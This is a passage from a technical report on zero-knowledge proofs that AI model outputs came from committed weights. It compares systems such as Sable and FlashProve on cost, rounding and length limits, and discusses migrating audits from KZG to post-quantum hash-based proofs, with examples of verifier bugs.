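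*Sable* rounds the inputs of each matrix product to 8 bits so that sums don't wrap around in its 31-bit field. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29, which is below the field's prime of about 2^31. *Sable* also proves that the numbers in every equation stay within limits.

Lookups need similar care. *Sable*'s lookup argument adds a fraction 1/(X + v) for each value v the prover looks up, then compares the total with a sum over the permitted table. Modulo 17, a forbidden value that appears 17 times contributes 17/(X + v), which is zero, so the check would miss it. In *Sable*'s field, where the prime is about two billion, a value would have to appear about two billion times to cancel out, but a reply of 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime, so that no value can cancel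 out.

The full list of intermediate values would not fit in memory either, so the prover goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recomputes values instead of storing them. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with *Sable*'s own software, and proving a 4,096-token reply costs 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. If an auditor challenged 60 decisions of this length, proving them would take about an hour and a half on one GPU and cost about $4. The proofs would total 7.9 GiB and take 19 minutes to check on one processor core.

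*Sable* gives a proven error bound of 2^−103 per round without relying on the disputed conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes. Of those 103 bits, 30 come from a small computational puzzle the prover must solve before it learns which entries to open. Under the bound that Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner proved for quantum attackers, this error guarantees security only up to about 2^51 quantum steps.

*Sable* isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits open-weight models better than secret ones. Adding zero knowledge might not slow the prover much. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool for making hash-based sum-check systems zero-knowledge, adds only about 3% to proving time. VEIL's security argument is new, but a computer-checked version supports its main theorems.

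### FlashProve

FlashProve hides the weights. Its developers include Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg, who also worked on the theory behind hash-based proofs. They proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but the Lean proofs do not cover the C++ and GPU code.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve works on a version with weights rounded to 4 bits and proves windows of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24. At 111 tokens a second, a batch takes about 220 seconds. By default, each proof establishes only that the one token after the window is the model's top choice. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. *Sable* points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a company could cut a reply short and still have a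 valid proof of the shorter one.

The random data that hides the opened entries of the encoded weights eventually runs out, so one commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches. A single GPU would take almost five years to reach this limit, but a thousand would take less than two days. An auditor who samples decisions is unlikely to come near it, while a company that wanted to prove every answer would have to keep replacing its commitment.

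### The proved model and the served model

All of these systems except Attestable's replace the model's fractions with integers throughout, which changes some answers. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's agreement was 93.2% on one set of texts and 90.6% on another. *Seal, Then Sample* first got nonsense from a small Llama model because the software rounded the values passed between layers to 12 bits. With 24 bits, agreement rose to about 85%.

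Choosing different tokens does not necessarily make a model's answers worse. *Sable*'s integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But two versions that agree on 86.3% of tokens would produce the same 20-token answer only about 5% of the time, assuming agreement at each token is independent. A company that wants to use the integer version to prove its answers later therefore has to serve that version from the start.

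Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next*. The company serves its model unchanged and records intermediate values as it runs. A proof then checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for normal hardware rounding errors. This scheme also uses a hash-based commitment. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller than *Sable*'s, took 450 seconds. This version still lacked a full argument that it is zero-knowledge.

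This comes with a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and the auditor might not notice. Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. But in a hiring audit, the auditor wants to catch a company that changes one word from "accept" to "reject".

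### What does post-quantum security cost?

Scaramuzza and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, testing several tools on the same small networks and the same 8-core machine. On a simple feed-forward network, EZKL took 0.5 seconds to make a proof and a hash-based STARK took 315 seconds. On a small image classifier, EZKL took 1.4 seconds and the STARK took 43 minutes. The STARK's proofs were about 12 times as large as EZKL's for the feed-forward network and about twice as large for the classifier. Checking a proof took 10 to 14 milliseconds with either tool.

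The STARK tool proved the execution of a program in Cairo, a general-purpose language, while EZKL compiled each network directly into a circuit, so their results don't show that post-quantum security makes proving hundreds of times slower. In the same test, a third tool, based on GKR, took 0.33 seconds on LeNet-5, compared with 66 seconds for EZKL. Both of these tools rely on elliptic curves, so the 200-fold difference comes from other design choices, not quantum security.

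In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) compared elliptic-curve systems such as Groth16 and Halo2 with the hash-based Winterfell and Plonky2 on identical networks. The networks were simple, and the systems differ in their fields and circuits as well as their commitments.

For large models, *Sable*, which is post-quantum, reports needing 40 to 64 times less proving time per weight and token than zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves. The two results are not directly comparable, because *Sable* proves a different model with different rounding, does not hide the weights, and uses GPU code written two years later. But part of its speed comes from doing arithmetic in a small field, which it could not do with elliptic curves.

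Differences in the number of tokens proved also distort per-token comparisons. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that proving 32 tokens with GPT-2 took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4, because much of the work depends on the weights, not the number of tokens. Short tests therefore make a system look slower per token than it would be on a long reply. This makes zkPyTorch's 150 seconds per token hard to compare with *Sable*'s average of 0.02 seconds, and the two also ran on different hardware, one on a single processor core and the other on a GPU.

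The increase in proof size is much clearer. FlashProve's proofs are about 100 times as large as the zkLLM proof that Anchuri and colleagues measured, and *Sable*'s are almost 800 times as large. Part of the increase comes from the larger models and, in *Sable*'s case, from a design that favours fast proving over short proofs. An auditor can still download either system's proofs easily.

A fair test would use the same sum-check prover and model throughout and change only the commitment scheme, from HyperKZG to a hash-based one such as WHIR. DeepProve would be a natural candidate because it relies mainly on sum-check. Jolt's switch to lattices is not a fair test, because its developers measured ordinary programs instead of neural networks and changed the hardware at the same time.

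### How far are these proofs from frontier models?

Model size is no longer the main obstacle. Earlier in 2026, Xia, Li and colleagues wrote in *Toward Web 4.0* that a language model with 13 billion weights was beyond the reach of current proof systems. FlashProve has since handled one about 30 times as large. Leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, so it is uncertain how much larger those are.

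The length of the text is a bigger problem. In the attention step, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. *Sable* reports that four separate replies of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds to prove, while a single reply of 16,384 tokens took 398. Both total the same number of tokens, so the extra 145 seconds come from attention. If this pattern continued, a text of 262,144 tokens, which Gemma 4 31B can process, would take about 15 hours on one GPU, assuming the prover had enough memory. FlashProve's published results stop at 1,024 tokens.

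The total computation is also large. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a commercial-style server needs to read the same text, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives 70 to 95. A company that proved every answer would need many times its current computing capacity. Proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the computation needed to read the prompts, and the auditor in the hiring example needs only 60 proofs.

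Ansari published an estimate in September 2026 that proofs of inference were five to ten years from deployment. FlashProve and *Sable* appeared two months later. For occasional audits of short answers, the remaining work is mostly engineering: serving an integer version of the model, supporting longer texts, and testing the software as thoroughly as the protocol.

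## What should an audit that relies on KZG do?

An audit that uses KZG on BLS12-381 can keep accepting proofs that the auditor checks on the day they arrive. Replacing a KZG commitment to the weights is more urgent, because the commitment has to bind for years. Once it stops binding, the company can no longer prove that a new commitment holds the same weights. An audit that uses BN254 has less time to change, because the December 2026 warning about that curve concerns attacks by ordinary computers.

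### Finding every elliptic curve

Replacing the proof system can leave elliptic curves in other parts of the audit. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA tells organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms. For the hiring audit, the inventory might look like this.

| Part | What someone who can compute discrete logarithms could do | Replacement |
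|---|---|---|
| Commitment c to the weights | pass off other weights as the committed ones | hash-based commitment |
| Proof of an answer | prove an answer the model never gave | hash-based proof |
| Wrapper around the proof | leave out the proof inside | the inner proof itself |
| Signature on each decision | invent a decision and sign it as the company | ML-DSA or SLH-DSA |
| Timestamp | backdate a forged proof | timestamp signed with SLH-DSA |
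| Encrypted connection | read recorded traffic | ML-KEM |

SLH-DSA is NIST's version of the hash-based signature scheme SPHINCS+. It suits timestamps that must last for decades because it doesn't depend on lattices, which Anthropic's quantum algorithm targets.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) orders US agencies to define a "cryptographic bill of materials" by March 2027. This is a list, in a form software can check automatically, of the cryptography in a product. An auditor could demand one from the company, but it would have to name the curve used in the proof system as well as the cryptography used for signatures and connections.

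### Wrapped proofs

Wrapping a large hash-based proof in Groth16 or PLONK saves blockchain fees. According to Succinct's *Proof Types*, a wrapped SP1 proof takes about 260 bytes with Groth16 and 868 with PLONK.

As with Polygon Hermez, someone who can forge the outer proof doesn't need a valid inner one. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* says the company's two hash-based provers are quantum safe but its Groth16 wrapper is not. It also gives the wrapper, which uses BN254, at least 99 bits of security, far above the 78 bits people were citing in December 2026.

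Reversing the order, by making a hash-based proof that an old KZG proof passes its check, doesn't help either. Once the company knows τ, it can forge the KZG proof and then truthfully prove that the forgery passes.

An auditor pays no blockchain fees, so it can ask for the inner proof instead. ProveKit's *Security and trust model* recommends this when quantum attacks are a concern, and Succinct's *SP1 Verifier* library can check unwrapped proofs. However, the inner proof may reveal secrets. Succinct's *Security Model* states that SP1's wrappers are zero-knowledge but the STARK proofs inside them are not. A company with secret weights would need a hash-based system that hides them, as FlashProve does.

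The inner proof may also depend on an elliptic curve. SP1 assumes that discrete logarithms are hard on a second curve. Succinct explains that SP1 uses this curve in its memory argument, which checks whether a program reads back the values it stored. Shor's algorithm would break that assumption too, so removing the wrapper does not make an SP1 proof post-quantum.

The auditor should ask for inner proofs in advance, since a company that needs only the wrapped version may delete them.

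### Linking a new commitment to the old one

In the KZG example modulo 17, the company committed to 3 + 2X + X² by publishing 4G. Suppose it now commits to the same polynomial with a hash-based scheme. The Ethereum Foundation's *How to use KZG commitments in proofs* describes how to show that both commitments are to the same polynomial. The company hashes the two commitments together to get a point x, opens both at x, and shows that the values are equal. If x is 2, both openings must give 11.

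If the company had put a different polynomial of degree at most 2 in the new commitment, the two polynomials would agree at no more than 2 of the 17 possible points. With 32 billion weights and the 255-bit field of BLS12-381, the chance of an accidental match is below 2^−219.

This works only while nobody knows τ. The polynomial 9 − X also has the KZG commitment 4G, so a company that knew τ could put it in the new commitment and open both commitments to 7 at X = 2, and the auditor would accept the swap. The company therefore has to make the link before KZG breaks, and somebody has to timestamp it, because a forger could make an equally convincing link afterward. On BN254, the auditor may want further evidence, such as a copy of the weights that a third party has held since the original commitment.

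The company must not be able to influence x. *Integration of Efficient Proof of Equivalence*, a design that links KZG commitments to RISC Zero proofs, explicitly requires this. An auditor can meet the requirement by drawing x at random after receiving both commitments. The opened value also reveals one equation about the weights. To avoid revealing this, the company can commit to a random polynomial under both schemes and open a random combination of that polynomial and the weight polynomial.

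The method requires both commitments to use the same field, but the fastest hash-based systems use fields of about 31 bits. With one of those systems, the new proof has to emulate arithmetic in KZG's larger field. The Ethereum Foundation estimates that 4,096 numbers require 4,095 hashes and 8,192 large-field operations. At two operations per number, 7 billion weights would require 14 billion operations, each taking dozens of multiplications in the small field. The company would do this only once per model, and a method designed for small weights might need less computation.

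If the company is willing to show its weights to one trusted party, such as an escrow agent, none of this is necessary. That party can compute both commitments from the same file and sign a statement that they commit to the same weights.

Even when everyone is honest, rounding can make the model in the new commitment slightly different from the old one. This happens, for example, if the old system stored weights as 16-bit integers and the new one uses 8-bit integers. The company then has to prove that it rounded the old weights correctly, or declare that a new model begins on that date.

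### Archiving and re-proving

For each old proof, the archive should contain the statement (c, x and y), the proof, the setup points and the version of the verification software. The company can hash a million such records into one Merkle tree and timestamp only the root. Proving later that a record was in the archive takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Whether this is enough depends on the audit's rules. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* distinguishes two possible rules. The first requires a proof to have been valid when the prover issued it, and the second requires it to pass the current verifier. A timestamped archive is enough under the first rule for proofs made before the break, but under the second the company has to prove the old answers again with a quantum-safe system.

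Re-proving requires the old weights, the applications and the seeds for any random choices. The new system must also reproduce the old integer arithmetic, or it may give a different answer. The company can limit the work to decisions that applicants can still challenge. The proving need not be expensive, judging by *Sable*'s cost of about $4 for 60 long replies.

### Requiring two proofs

After Anthropic's lattice results, CIRG encouraged hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid audit, the company proves each answer twice, and the auditor accepts only if both proofs pass. If one proof uses KZG and the other is hash-based, a cheater without a quantum computer would have to defeat both. The KZG proof would then provide some protection against a flaw in the newer hash-based software. After a quantum computer breaks KZG, only the hash-based proof would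 protect the auditor. Pairing a hash-based proof with a lattice-based one would keep two independent defences.

A hybrid weakens secrecy, however, because both proofs depend on the same weights and an attacker has to break the zero knowledge of only one of them.

The rule that both proofs must pass is essential. During a migration, an auditor may temporarily accept either the old or the new format to give the company time to switch. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* recommends publishing an end date for this period and warns that accepting either format is safe only until the old scheme is broken. After that, a cheater could submit a forged proof in the old format.

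Generating two proofs takes roughly the sum of their individual times, which is practical for 60 sampled decisions but not for every answer a company gives. The company could reduce the work by running one sum-check and committing to its polynomials under both schemes. But both schemes would then have to use the same field, and an error in the shared software could let a false claim pass both checks.

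The auditor could also request the second proof for only some of the challenges, but this weakens the audit against a company that can forge KZG proofs, because only the challenges with a second proof can expose its false decisions. Suppose such a company cheats on 5% of its decisions. If the auditor demands a hash-based proof for a random tenth of the 60 challenges instead of all of them, the chance of catching at least one false decision falls from 95% to 26%.

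### Faulty code

Post-quantum mathematics does not protect an auditor against mistakes in the program being proved. For example, Google published a zero-knowledge proof in place of its quantum circuits, and Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm forged a better result two weeks later.

Google's program took a secret circuit as input, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs and counted its gates. SP1 proved that the program had run correctly. Each instruction in the circuit contained a number for the type of gate, which should have been from 0 to 17, but the program never checked this. It used the number first to choose which counter to increase and then to choose which operation to perform. Trail of Bits found out-of-range values that made the program perform Toffoli gates without counting them.

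The program also did not check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. If all three qubits of a Toffoli gate are the same, the gate sets that qubit to 0 whatever its original value, which no real Toffoli gate can do. This let Trail of Bits use ordinary, irreversible logic instead of designing a quantum circuit.

The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, but its circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. Google's version with the fewest qubits had 1,175 qubits, 17 million operations and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The forged proof passed Google's original verifier. Google has since fixed the program, and the flaw does not affect the paper's scientific claims.

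In an AI audit, the secret weights take the place of Google's secret circuit, and they come from the company under audit, which has a motive to cheat. The auditor should therefore make sure that the program rejects malformed weight files. Succinct advises users with critical applications to accept proofs only from approved provers, who add their own sanity check, but this doesn't help when the prover is the company under audit.

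*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a bug in a library for OpenVM, another system for proving that a program ran correctly. The library checks pairing equations, so a program might use it to verify old KZG proofs. To check an equation, the library must establish that a certain number f is an r-th power, where r is the order of the curve's group. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation, so the library lets the prover supply two hints, c and s. In simplified form, it then checks that f·s = c^r. The factor s must come from a smaller field whose elements are all r-th powers, so that it can't affect the result.

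The library did not check where s came from. In a small example modulo 17, let r = 2 and let the permitted values of s be 1, 4, 13 and 16, which are all squares. The number 3 is not a square, and multiplying it by a permitted s never gives a square. But a cheater who can choose s = 6 gets 3·6 = 18, which equals 1 modulo 17 and is a square. A prover could use the same method to make any false pairing equation pass. The flaw was in the library, not in OpenVM's proof system, and version 1.6.0 fixed it. An AI tool called zkao found the bug after scanning for more than nine and a half hours. General-purpose models with simpler instructions had found nothing exploitable in the same code.

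Hash-based proof software has also had serious bugs. L2BEAT lists two soundness fixes between March and June 2025 in Plonky3, a library that SP1 uses. Older elliptic-curve software is not necessarily safer. In May 2026, a researcher found a missing constraint in Zcash's Orchard circuit that could have let attackers create coins undetected. The flaw had been there since 2022, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*.

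### Standards and deadlines

No official post-quantum standard for zero-knowledge proofs exists yet. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017, last updated August 2026) lists final standards only for encryption keys and signatures. On its page about zero-knowledge proofs, NIST says it is following developments "toward future useful standards".

In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued a call for new kinds of cryptographic schemes, with a category for zero-knowledge proofs. NIST records that five teams had presented previews in this category by October, including SmallWood (hash-based), LaZer (lattice-based) and Schmivitz (VOLE-in-the-head). It had not yet set a deadline for full submissions. The process will lead to a report that may recommend further steps, not directly to a standard. ISO/IEC (2026) published a standard on zero-knowledge proofs in February, but it gives guidelines for protecting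 personal data and does not specify a post-quantum proof system.

An auditor can therefore require standard signatures and a standard hash function, but must judge the rest of the proof system without an official benchmark. Regenscheid (2026) confirms in a presentation for NIST that symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of classical security remain approved.

The official migration dates also leave out zero-knowledge proofs.

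| Source of the date | Requirement or target |
|---|---|
| US rules for national security systems | quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from January 2027 |
| White House order | most important federal systems: keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| NIST draft | quantum-vulnerable algorithms deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |
| UK guidance | milestones in 2028, 2031 and 2035 |
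| EU roadmap | high-risk systems by 2030, medium-risk systems by 2035 |
| Google's own target | 2029 |

The White House order also calls for a rule that would make certain federal contractors follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030. Under this rule, an AI company that sells to the government might have to replace its signatures but could keep using KZG, because NIST has no standard for zero-knowledge proofs. The audit agreement therefore needs its own deadline to stop using KZG.

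### When to switch

There are good reasons not to replace the whole proof system immediately. The Ethereum Foundation estimates that hash-based proofs are 100 to 1,000 times larger than pairing-based ones. It also notes that developers have to rebuild their circuits for the new system and that pairing-based tools are more mature. A company that switches now may have to switch again when a standard appears. An audit can also wait if it uses BLS12-381 and nobody will re-check its proofs.

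However, proof size matters little in an audit, and the time a migration takes is a strong reason to begin. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* cites an estimate by the cryptologist Andreas Renz that replacing a deeply embedded proof system takes three to five years. A project that started in January 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2032, and Drake puts the chance of a quantum attack on Bitcoin's curve by 2032 at 10% or more. Renz's estimate is for blockchains, whose users have to coordinate the change, so one company and one auditor could probably move faster.

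The company can protect its commitment before it chooses a new proof system. When it releases a model, it can publish a SHA-256 Merkle root of the weights alongside the KZG commitment, with random data in each leaf to prevent guessing. Hashing 32 billion 8-bit weights, or 32 gigabytes, takes a few minutes at most. A later quantum-safe proof could refer to this root and would not need KZG. It would have to cover about 500 million SHA-256 steps. At the speed reported for Flock, that would take a little over three hours on one laptop core, plus the work of connecting the result to the proof about the model. A model that already has only a KZG commitment still needs the link described above.

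NIST (2025) uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace algorithms while a system keeps running securely. An audit agreement can provide for this by requiring the company to keep its old weights and inputs, and to supply proofs in a new format when the auditor asks.
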